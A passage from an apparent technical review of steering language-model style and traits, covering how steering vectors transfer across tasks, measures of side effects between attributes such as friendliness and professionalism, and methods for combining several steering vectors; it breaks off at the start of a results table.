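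Some vectors work as well on a new task as vectors made from that task. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used vectors associated with particular languages to improve performance on multilingual tests. Vectors from a test of logical relations between sentences raised the score on maths problems from 73.6 to 77.0, slightly more than vectors from the maths problems themselves (76.5). These tests measured task success, not style.

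A result from one task is weak evidence about another, even for the same model and trait. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of 0.15 for emotions, but that figure comes from 19 prompts and may be wrong for emails. A developer should tune and test a vector on the kind of text it will be used for. This also applies to monitoring, where researchers use vectors to detect a trait instead of producing it, because a vector built from short questions may miss the trait in an email.

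The Columbia experiment also can't show whether the vectors themselves failed to transfer or only their settings did. Retuning the strength on the emails and summaries would help distinguish these possibilities. If that restored the trait, the vector would still be useful. A fairer comparison of the tasks would also test every trait on both, with a single judge and an unsteered baseline.

### One vector, different inputs

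A vector's effect can also vary within a single task. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about the personality and views of AI assistants. For each question, they compared the logit of the answer that shows a behaviour with the logit of the answer that doesn't, before and after steering Llama 2 7B.

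Braun and colleagues found that steering had a positive effect on average, but shifted the difference between the two logits in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A positive average can hide such failures. For example, if steering raises the difference by 3 on one question and by 1 on another, but lowers it by 1 on a third, the average effect is still +1.

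A move in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, because the preferred option may still have the higher logit. Steering may also work differently on multiple-choice questions about personality than on requests for rhyming emails. Still, an average can hide many failures, so a paper should also report how many individual outputs improved.

Building steering vectors from better prompts may not make them more reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compares vectors built with seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or examples. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet worked about equally well. The paper suggests that some behaviours are too complicated for any single direction to represent.

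Fan and colleagues found that the range of steering strengths that worked in free writing varied between prompts, but varied more between traits.

### Can anyone predict which traits will work?

Testing a vector properly requires generating and scoring many texts, so a cheap forecast would be useful. One approach is to look at the activations from which the vector is built. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compare the length of the steering vector with the variation within each set of examples:

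signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

Each variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in an activation. In the earlier toy example, the polite texts had activations of (3, 2) and (1, 0), the rude texts had (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the vector was (2, 0). Its squared length is 4 and each set has a variance of 2, so the ratio is 4 / (2 + 2) = 1. If the second number, which depends on the topic, were 4 or −2 instead of 2 or 0, the vector would stay the same, but each variance would rise to 10 and the ratio would fall to 0.2. With so much variation from other sources, a vector computed from a limited sample is less likely to point in the right direction.

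Across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the answers. Braun and colleagues had similarly found that steering works better when the positive and negative examples are clearly separated and the differences between them point in similar directions.

Bas and Novak found no such relationship for their 50 behaviours. The gap between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.05 with the average trait score in written answers. The paper describes this gap both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it's unclear which they measured. Either way, they didn't divide it by the variation within each set. In the toy example, the gap stays the same while the signal-to-noise ratio drops by 80%, so the two findings may not conflict. Multiple-choice answers may also be easier to predict than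 written ones.

Robertson and colleagues' results on written answers fall in between. They measured how much a trait's direction changes from one question to another. Suppose that making a reply about traffic politer changes the activations by (2, 0), while making a reply about food politer changes them by (0, 2). The average, (1, 1), fits neither. They call this property granularity:

granularity = average similarity within a question / average similarity overall

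A granularity near 1 means the direction stays about the same from question to question, and a higher value means it changes. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with a trait's best steering result, so it explains only about a fifth of the variation. It could also help explain poor transfer, because a direction that differs between two questions may differ even more between a question and an email.

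Other forecasts work well on tasks with short, definite answers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, converts activations at intermediate layers into token predictions and counts how often the correct answer comes first. Accuracy at the best layer correlated with the effect of steering at 0.86 to 0.91. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between a model's accuracy without steering and its accuracy with steering, on tasks such as forming the past tense. Neither measure is easy to apply to style, because a polite email has no single correct next word. Steering can also fail when the model already has the ability, as Qwen could follow PLUME's preferences when asked, but steering failed for several of them.

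Fan and colleagues' program compares a model's activations with and without steering over the first six tokens of its answer, then predicts whether the full answer will be steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. On 30 traits it hadn't seen in training, it reached an F1 of about 0.7, averaged over the three outcomes. It identified excessive steering most reliably and often misclassified successful steering as too weak.

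The program can also choose a strength for each prompt by testing the most promising strengths first. This achieved about 98% of a full search's success rate while generating only about 11% as much text. The method still requires a finished vector and can't help when no strength works.

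## Does changing one attribute change others?

Asking a language model to make a text harder to read often makes it more formal too, and asking a chatbot to be friendly tends to make its replies less professional. A test that scores only the requested attribute can't detect side effects like these.

Two studies measured side effects across a set of attributes. Chang and colleagues applied formulas to rewritten texts, while Cho and colleagues had a language model compare chatbot replies. Both studies steered mostly with written instructions, so side effects aren't limited to activation steering.

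### Steering error and its two parts

Chang and colleagues treat every text as a point in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty (the Flesch–Kincaid grade), formality (Heylighen and Dewaele's score), variety of vocabulary, and length. They rescale each so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of their source texts. For reading difficulty, 0 means grade 2.8 and 1 means grade 12.9.

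Call the source text s, the target t and the model's output o. The steering error is the distance between the target and the output:

steering error = ‖t − o‖

This error has two parts. The part along the line from s to t shows that the model changed the text too much or too little. The part at right angles to that line shows that the text drifted sideways. Chang and colleagues divide the first part by the size of the requested change and the second by the size of the actual change:

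miscalibration = (size of the part of t − o along t − s) / ‖t − s‖

orthogonality = (size of the part of t − o at right angles to t − s) / ‖o − s‖

Suppose a user wants a text to become harder to read without becoming more formal, and the model changes both:

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Target | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Target minus output | 0.1 | −0.3 |

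The user asked for a change of 0.4 and the output fell short by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Formality also drifted by 0.3, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 in all, and orthogonality is the drift divided by that total, 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. A value of 1 means that the text changed only in attributes that weren't requested. Here the angle is 45°, because the text gained as much formality as difficulty.

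### A test with 2,048 goals

For their main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 source texts and set 32 goals for each. Each goal was to change three of the four attributes, chosen at random, by between 0.1 and 0.7 and keep the fourth the same. The prompt named the three changes and told the model to alter nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. Before scoring the changes, the team sorted them into the same coarse steps as the prompt's wording, so that a model wouldn't be penalised for misjudging what "slightly" means.

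The goals were sampled evenly instead of being copied from real chats, where people often ask for a text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for one that is more formal and shorter. If a model always lengthens a text when making it more formal, it will seem to succeed on the common request, and only the rare one will reveal the problem. A benchmark built from real chats would contain few of these rare requests, so it would make the model look easier to steer than it is.

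The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models generally came closer to the requested amount of change. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B, but orthogonality hardly improved. Llama 3.3 had the lowest median orthogonality of all the models tested, at 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba showed the same pattern.

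However, not all of that 0.718 comes from changes to the attribute that should have stayed the same. Each request named three attributes, and changing them in the wrong proportions also counts as sideways movement. If a user asks to raise both difficulty and formality by 0.4, and the model raises only difficulty by that amount, orthogonality is 0.71, even though the model changed nothing it wasn't asked to change.

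The evidence for true side effects is clearer in requests that mention reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama 3.3 made easy, informal texts harder to read, it also made them more formal. Its median steering error was also lower when it was asked to change both attributes in the same direction (0.404) than in opposite directions (0.535).

### Can better prompts or training remove the drift?

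Chang and colleagues tried several other prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. In some they asked the model to plan its edits first, and in others they suggested specific edits. The best prompt cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high with all of them.

One of the published prompts shows a possible reason. It is meant to make a text longer, more formal and less varied in vocabulary, and it includes a suggestion to combine short sentences into longer, more complex ones. That also raises the reading grade, which was supposed to stay the same. The team took these suggestions from the model's own plans, so the model's plan for a more formal text already included a step that raises the reading grade.

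Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404 and an orthogonality of 0.673, which beat a single attempt by any of the models, including GPT-4.1 with an error of 0.429. The small model can evidently produce good rewrites, but it rarely does. The gains also took a lot of computation, since each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

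The team then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They limited the task to reading difficulty and formality, requested one change at a time, and rewarded low steering error. The table shows averages over 1,024 goals for new texts. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the task was easier.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
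|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training brought the size of the requested change much closer to the target but did not reduce the share of change that was unrequested. The original model scored low on orthogonality, which measures that share, partly because it returned the source text unchanged for 13% of the goals, and an unchanged text has no unrequested changes. Its miscalibration of 0.986 is close to the 1 it would have scored by copying every text. The trained model stopped copying and changed the texts much more. Since a similar share of this larger change was unrequested, the amount of unrequested change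 probably grew.

Chang and colleagues see a sign of progress in requests to change both attributes, because training almost closed the gap between changes in the same direction and changes in opposite directions. Orthogonality (lower is better) went from 0.216 to 0.322 for same-direction changes and from 0.330 to 0.317 for opposite-direction changes. The gap therefore closed mainly because the model got worse at the easier, same-direction requests. That may be partly because it stopped copying.

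Individual rewrites show that training can help, though. The team asked for a more formal but easier version of a Reddit post and published the result with the largest improvement in sideways drift:

| Version | Opening words | Reading grade | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "well this happened last night past midnight" | 6.0 | 41.2 |
| Before training | "The aforementioned incident transpired last night" | 13.2 | 64.0 |
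| After training | "The events of last night occurred after midnight" | 5.8 | 53.7 |

The trained model still used longer words than the original post, but it shortened sentences from about 22 words to 12.5, which kept the reading grade low.

In another example, the trained model had to make a news story much more informal. It added so much filler, such as "just totally getting roasted", that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33 and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. This is a side effect as measured by the reading-grade formula, but it is less clear whether readers would find the chatty version harder.

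### Thirteen style words in eight models

Cho and colleagues studied side effects in chatbot replies, using the thirteen style words from their survey of chatbot prompts. They took 100 opening messages from everyday conversations and 100 from requests for help with a task. Each model answered every message once without a style instruction and five times for each style word, with an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response". Every prompt also set a target length.

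The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared each styled reply with the neutral one on all thirteen words. This gives a 13 × 13 table of win rates for each model and each kind of conversation. A win rate of 50% means the instruction had no effect on that attribute. Each table has 156 cells in which the judged word differs from the instructed one, and each of these is a possible side effect.

Side effects were common. On average, these win rates differed from 50% by 16.6 percentage points. In 56% of the cells, the shift was at least 10 points and statistically significant. This share ranged from 26% to 73% across tables, so side effects were much less common in some models than in others, at least in some settings.

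The paper's best-known example is that friendly replies are less professional. In everyday conversation, this side effect ranked first in six of the eight models. In a repeat of the test on new messages, the friendly replies of these six models won only 9% to 36% of the comparisons on professionalism. The top-ranked side effect for Llama 3.1 8B was that asking it to be curious made it less informative.

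Cho and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B list the differences between friendly and neutral replies by Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. The friendly replies contained more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", more good wishes and more follow-up questions. In 62% of the pairs, only the friendly reply had an exclamation mark. The share was 67% among pairs in which the judge rated the friendly reply less professional, and 29% among the others.

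Gemma also became less efficient when asked to be an expert. Its replies added alternatives, risks and exceptions, which can make the answer harder to find. The effect was weakest in tasks that leave little room for additions, such as answering questions about a given passage.

### What counts as a side effect?

The "six of eight" result depends on how the team ranked the effects. They wanted to find surprising ones, so they compared each win rate W with the similarity C of the two style words. A separate language model had turned each word into a vector, and C measures how closely two of these vectors point in the same direction. They then put both numbers on a common scale:

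N = (W − 0.5) / (typical spread of the win rates)

Z = (C − average C) / (typical spread of the similarities)

score = |N − Z| × (the smaller of |N| and |Z|)

The score is zero unless N and Z have opposite signs and the win rate differs significantly from 50%. For example, an instruction that lowers a closely related attribute, with N = −2 and Z = 1, scores 3 × 1 = 3. An instruction with twice as strong an effect (N = −4) on a less related attribute (Z = −1) scores 0 because, under the rule, a less related attribute is expected to fall.

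This rule discards most of the effects. Across all the tables, 1,400 of the 2,496 cells differed significantly from 50% under a strict correction for multiple tests, but only 445 of those also had a score above zero. The share of style pairs with side effects is therefore 56% or 18%, depending on the definition. The team ranked only interpersonal words, such as "friendly", for everyday conversation, and only practical ones, such as "expert", for tasks.

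The similarity of two words may not reflect what people expect. Word vectors mainly reflect the contexts in which words occur, so even opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can have similar vectors. The rule counts it as surprising when a friendlier reply sounds less professional, but many people would not be surprised by this. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't show whether an effect is unwanted or conflicts with what users expect.

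Picking the top result out of many also tends to exaggerate effects. For GPT-5-mini, the rule selected the finding that professional replies to task requests were more empathetic. On new messages, the professional replies were judged more empathetic in only 46% of comparisons, so the effect had disappeared or reversed.

#### The choice of judge

GPT-5.5, the second judge, gave similar averages to GPT-OSS-120B. Their win rates differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, which is small compared with the effect of friendliness on professionalism but about as large as some of the side effects found in tasks. For example, professional replies by GPT-OSS-20B won 47% of the comparisons on friendliness.

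Both judges also come from OpenAI and may share an idea of what "professional" means. If they both penalize exclamation marks as unprofessional, every cheerful reply will lose, whatever a human reader might think. The judges had to choose one reply even when they detected no difference, so a small cue could decide many comparisons.

Formulas avoid this problem, but they can show a side effect that a reader wouldn't notice, or miss one that a reader would. When Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge which version of a text was more formal, its judgments matched their formula 73% of the time. Agreement was about the same for reading difficulty, and 67% for variety of vocabulary. The judge was a small model, so some of the disagreement may come from its errors.

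### Four remedies

Cho and colleagues tried to undo the top-ranked side effect of each model in each kind of conversation. They compared four methods:

- Prompting names both attributes, as in "Please be friendly but professional". If the side effect is an increase, the prompt says "but not" instead.
- Steering keeps the original instruction and adds a steering vector for the affected attribute, or subtracts it.
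- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give the replies that the combined prompt produced, even when the prompt names only the first attribute.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer those replies to the ones with the side effect.

The first two columns of figures show the average change in win rate, in percentage points. For the side effect, a positive number is a change in the desired direction. The last two columns give the number of cases in which the requested style dropped below 50% and the number in which the affected attribute ended up on the desired side of 50%.

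| Remedy | Requested style | Side effect | Requested style lost | Side effect undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −13.5 | +28.5 | 2 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Steering | −21.9 | +19.2 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| SFT | −22.1 | +26.6 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| DPO | −26.9 | +29.8 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

All four methods weakened the requested style on average. Prompting weakened it least, but its figures cover 16 cases, while the others cover only the 12 that use downloadable models. In the paper's detailed results for those 12 cases, prompting has an average loss of about 17 points and a gain of about 32, better than the other three methods on both measures.

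A large gain in the table can mean that a remedy went too far. When Qwen3.5-9B was professional in replies to task requests, it won 40% of the comparisons on friendliness. DPO raised this to 96% but cut professionalism from 66% to 31%, so the model had swapped one style for the other. Gemma 4 31B became very slightly more professional when asked to be impartial, winning 55% of the comparisons on professionalism. Telling it not to be professional lowered this to 20%, but also lowered impartiality from 75% to 39%.

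The comparison also puts steering at a disadvantage. Cho and colleagues chose the layer where each vector most strongly affected its own attribute, without checking how much of the requested style survived, and they didn't adjust the steering strength. In one published example, the steered model didn't receive the instruction to be friendly, contrary to the procedure described in the paper. If this also happened in other examples, the vector didn't cause all of the lost friendliness.

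A weaker correction might preserve more of the requested style, but it would probably also do less to repair the side effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and found that both the intended effect and the side effects generally grow as steering gets stronger. The side effects it measured were losses in areas such as fluency, knowledge and safety, not changes in other styles.

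### A fault of the model or a fact of language?

Some styles are linked in human writing. Official letters tend to have longer words and fewer exclamation marks than notes to friends, and a model trained on both will reproduce the pattern. Chang and colleagues found positive correlations between several of their attributes in the source texts, before any model had changed them.

But a tendency in human writing doesn't force a writer to follow it. Three versions of the request about Mill Street show this:

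| Version | Formality | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Send me your comments by Friday." | 50 | 2.5 |
| "The deadline for the submission of comments is Friday." | 89 | 6.3 |
| "Comments are due by Friday." | 80 | 2.9 |

The third version gains most of the formality and adds less than half a grade of difficulty. The obvious way to raise either formality or difficulty also raises the other, but a careful writer can raise one with little effect on the other.

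Friendliness and professionalism seem to be linked in the same loose sense. The table shows win rates against neutral replies for the six models whose top-ranked side effect was a loss of professionalism.

| Model | Asked to be friendly: friendly | Professional | Asked for both: friendly | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 36% | 83% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 16% | 73% | 61% |
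| Gemma 4 E4B | 84% | 23% | 62% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 22% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 15% | 77% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95% | 9% | 76% | 60% |

When asked to be both friendly and professional, all six models wrote replies that were, on average, friendlier and more professional than the neutral ones, so the two styles are compatible. Five of the six wrote less friendly replies than when they were asked only to be friendly, so there may be a limit to how friendly a professional reply can be. Gemini's replies improved on both counts, which suggests the limit isn't always reached.

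Cho and colleagues found that the effect of one style on another can depend on which one is requested. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful. In tasks, asking for expert replies made them seem more curious, but asking for curious replies made them seem less expert. This is another reason to doubt that models simply copy correlations from human text, because if two styles merely tended to occur together, asking for either should strengthen the other.

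Each style word seems to prompt its own set of habits. A helpful reply may include an offer of further help, which sounds outgoing, while an outgoing reply may use its words for small talk. The fixed length may add to this, because every friendly phrase in a reply of about 30 words leaves less room for information. Without a length limit, however, long replies could look more expert just because they contain more. In an earlier version of the study, with three models and no such limit, concise replies won only 26% of the comparisons on expertise.

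Chang and colleagues tried to test directly whether the model creates the links between attributes. They predicted the scores of Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites from the source texts and the requests, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. For many attributes that rose together in the source texts, the differences between predicted and actual scores moved in opposite directions. The team concludes that the model adds links of its own, but calls the analysis preliminary. The analysis may also miss the most important kind of link. If the model always adds formality when asked for a harder text, the prediction already includes the added formality, so it won't appear in the differences.

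Whether a side effect is a fault depends partly on what the user asked for. Someone who asks only for a friendly reply hasn't specified how professional it should be, and may want the informality that usually comes with warmth. Added formality is harder to excuse when the user has said to change nothing else. Even then, the user might mean that the story's events and names should stay the same, not its score on a formula based on parts of speech.

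Neither study asked people to do the same tasks. If skilled editors, given the same texts and instructions, also added formality whenever they made a text harder to read, the drift would more likely come from English or the formulas than from language models. If the editors didn't add formality, we could reasonably expect a model not to either.

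## Can several attributes be set at once?

A council might want its message about Mill Street to be both polite and easy to read. In a prompt, it can simply ask for both. With steering vectors, the obvious approach is to multiply each attribute's vector by its own strength and add them all to the residual stream. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) gives the formula for n attributes:

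h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

An experimenter can also add each vector at a different layer. Either way, each attribute is usually weaker than it would be alone, and the quality of the text often drops. Researchers have designed several methods to reduce these problems, but the few direct comparisons between them have produced conflicting results.

### Why adding vectors can fail

Vectors for different attributes often share part of their direction. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for five tones in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The casual and empathetic vectors had a similarity of 0.46, so they pointed partly the same way, while the concise and expert vectors had a similarity of −0.45, so they would partly cancel out if added together.

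Adding two steering vectors can weaken each one's push along its own direction, as a two-dimensional example shows. If the concise vector is (2, 0) and the expert vector is (−1, 2), their cosine similarity is about −0.45 and their sum is (1, 2). The share of each attribute's push that remains is the dot product of the sum with that attribute's vector, divided by that vector's squared length. This is 2/4, or 50%, for conciseness and 3/5, or 60%, for the expert tone.

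A common remedy is to orthogonalise the vectors, which means removing from the second vector the part that lies along the first:

v₂⊥ = v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁) v̂₁

Here v̂₁ is the first vector scaled to length 1. The expert vector becomes (0, 2) and the sum becomes (2, 2). The table also shows a pair with positive overlap, (2, 0) for casual and (1, 2) for empathetic.

| Pair | Method | Sum | Push towards the first | Push towards the second |
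|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | Plain addition | (1, 2) | 50% | 60% |
| Concise, expert | Orthogonalised | (2, 2) | 100% | 40% |
| Casual, empathetic | Plain addition | (3, 2) | 150% | 140% |
| Casual, empathetic | Orthogonalised | (2, 2) | 100% | 120% |

Orthogonalising two vectors reduces the overshoot when they overlap. When they conflict, it restores the first attribute but weakens the second, so the result depends on the order of the vectors.

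Vectors also differ in length, and a long one can dominate the sum. Among the personality traits that Ghasemi and colleagues compared, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times at layer 14. The trait with the longest vector also changed from layer to layer. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this imbalance, but some traits need stronger steering than others.

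The sum of several steering vectors can also be too large for the text to stay coherent. Four vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have a sum of length 2. If each was already at the greatest length that keeps the text coherent, the sum is twice that limit. Averaging them instead gives a vector of length 0.5, which is within the limit, but each attribute then gets only a quarter of its original strength.

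### Four ways to combine vectors

Subbiah and colleagues tested combinations of the writing traits from PLUME, the benchmark for personalised writing. They had already tuned a layer and a strength for each trait on its own. They then compared four methods:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove the overlap from the second vector, multiply each vector by its tuned strength and add them.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own tuned layer. If both have the same layer, move one of them down a layer.
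- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its tuned strength and take the average.
- **Unit norm:** scale each vector to length 1, take the average and multiply it by one shared strength.

The team tried the unit-norm method at two layers, which makes five settings per model. The table shows how far trait scores fell, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the team steered two traits at once instead of one, and how coherent the text was. The team regarded text with a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent.

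| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Only the unit-norm method kept the text coherent. At layer 20 it also had the smallest loss of any method in Qwen, but its average score was higher for one trait than for the other (63.0 versus 49.7).

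The first two methods probably had poor coherence because the team had tuned each strength for one trait alone, leaving many vectors already near the limit of coherence. The unit-norm method used gentler strengths, set to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer, while the individual strengths could be as high as about five times a vector's length. Part of the unit-norm method's advantage may therefore come from weaker steering rather than from a better way of combining vectors.

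Also, the first three methods can differ only when two traits share a tuned layer. If the tuned layers are different, the orthogonalised method and the tuned mean both become the different-layers method.

The team then steered up to four traits at once on PLUME's emails and summaries. Trait scores fell with every method as the number of traits grew, and with four traits, the text from most methods showed little or no trace of them. The best compromise was the unit-norm method at layer 20 for Qwen and the tuned mean for Llama.

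With the unit-norm method, coherence rose as the team added traits. This fits the arithmetic above, because an average of more vectors tends to be shorter. A higher strength might restore some of the traits, but it would have to be retuned for each number of traits. Tuning a separate strength for each trait quickly becomes impractical, since ten values per trait give 100 combinations for two traits and 10,000 for four.

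Only part of the loss with four traits comes from combining them, since some were hard to steer even alone and many vectors worked less well on emails and summaries.

### Changing the strength at every token

A model may not need equally strong steering throughout a text. Once it has written "Could you", the sentence is likely to stay polite without further steering. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) used this idea in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* to avoid steering more strongly than necessary.

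They built their steering vectors from prompts with four worked examples each, which either showed an attribute or showed its opposite. At every token, their method sets the strength for each attribute as follows:

1. Calculate the probabilities of the next token without steering.
2. Calculate them again with steering at a strength of 2.
3. Keep only the most likely tokens from each calculation.
4. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and use the result as the strength, up to a maximum of 2.

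The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a token's probability without steering and q its probability with steering, then

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

In the earlier toy example, the next sentence began with "Send", "Could" or "Kindly" with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Steering at a strength of 2 changed these to 1%, 27% and 72%. The divergence is about 2.4, so the method would use its maximum strength. If the model has already written "Could", "you" follows with a probability of 90% without steering and 95% with it. The divergence is then about 0.02, so the method would hardly steer.

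Scalena and colleagues compared this with three simpler schedules on an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Steering only the first token mostly failed. When steered towards Italian, the model once began its answer with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, giving "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering worked better but produced nonsense when it was too strong. Reducing the strength steadily did less damage.

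The right strength depended on the attribute. A declining strength could be set quite high for languages without doing much harm, but even slight steering towards formal or informal writing raised perplexity considerably. Steering towards formality helped little because the model was already formal by default.

The team paired Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese with either unsafe answers or informal writing. The dynamic method gave the best balance of attribute strength and fluency in most cases. Its steering strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens. When the team put worked examples in the prompt instead of steering, the model used the requested language but mostly failed to write informally.

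The main drawback is extra computation, because the model has to predict each token with and without steering before the method can choose a strength. The results come from one model, and the team measured success with classifiers and perplexity, without human readers.

### Following a classifier

A fixed vector pushes every activation in the same direction. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which computes a new direction for each activation. Like the older method PPLM, it relies on a small classifier.

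The classifier reads an activation and gives a score for every tone it knows. K-Steering combines the scores into a loss, a number that falls as the text gets closer to what the user wants:

L(a) = average score of the unwanted tones − average score of the wanted tones

It then calculates the gradient ∇L, which shows how the loss would change if each number in the activation rose slightly, and moves the activation the opposite way:

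a′ = a − α∇L(a)

The classifier in K-Steering is a small neural network, so its gradient, and therefore the best steering direction, can depend on the activation. For example, the direction that makes an already concise answer sound more expert can differ from the one that does so for a long answer. If the classifier were a simple weighted sum, the gradient would be the same everywhere and K-Steering would amount to adding a fixed vector. Once the classifier is trained, users can request any combination of its tones without more training.

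Oozeer and colleagues created two sets of questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in tones such as expert, cautious or casual, and DebateMix has 978 questions that suit ten styles of argument. They used a separate classifier on activations from the model's last layer to measure how much steering raised the average probability of the requested tones. Each cell below gives the result for averaged steering vectors, then for K-Steering.

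| Tones requested | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11, 0.37 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.24, 0.46 |
| Two | 0.13, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| Three | 0.04, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.07 |

K-Steering did better in every case except two tones on Mistral, although the paper describes it as better throughout. Its gains shrank as the number of tones grew, partly because the measured probabilities of all the tones add up to 1, so three requested tones can't average more than a third each.

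The measure may also favour K-Steering, because the classifier that scored the results had the same design as the one used for steering. To check the measure, Oozeer and colleagues gave an LLM judge the 15 combinations where the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most. The judge picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of them. With three attributes, it picked averaged vectors in three of five cases.

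Ghasemi and colleagues later tested K-Steering on ToneBank, relying mainly on an LLM judge instead of a classifier. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each requested tone from 0 to 10.

| Model | Tones | Unsteered | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Two | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Three | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
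| Qwen2.5 7B | Three | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |

Here K-Steering did no better than the unsteered model. On Qwen, it had almost no effect even with a single tone, scoring 4.10, the same as the unsteered model. The steering strength chosen in the search may therefore have been too low.

ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues' own method, rotates the activation instead of adding a vector to it. It finds the part of the activation that relates to the requested tones and turns that part towards the tones the current token lacks. The rotation preserves the activation's length, so the team could use it at every layer. An optional small push strengthens tones that are barely present.

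ORBIT scored higher than added vectors for two tones, but slightly lower for three tones on two of the models. Its gain over the unsteered model also shrank, from 2.3–2.9 points for one tone to 0.4–0.6 for three. It did much better than added vectors on a set of personality traits such as humour, empathy and deception.

K-Steering is flexible, but it takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector because it has to run the classifier forwards and backwards during generation. Adding a new tone also requires collecting labelled examples and retraining the classifier.

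### Gates that learn to work together

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, published in October 2026, keeps ordinary steering vectors but learns how strongly to apply them. Each attribute has a gate at every layer, a small formula that calculates the strength α from the current activation h:

α = w · h + b

The method then adds α times the attribute's direction to the activation. Suppose the first number of an activation again reflects politeness, and training has produced the gate α = 1 − 0.5 × (first number). The activation (0, 1) gives α = 1, while (2, 1), which is already polite, gives α = 0 and is left unchanged.

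Training changes only the weights w and the number b. Each attribute had 60 training examples, most of them answers that a larger model wrote in the target style. The gates were trained to make such answers more likely. An extra term in the training objective kept the steering strength from moving too far from the best constant value, because otherwise a gate might apply almost no steering.

The table shows results for single styles, averaged over nine models. Each score is the harmonic mean of the style's strength and the answer's relevance, so it is low if either is low.

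| Target style | Prompt | Constant strength | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
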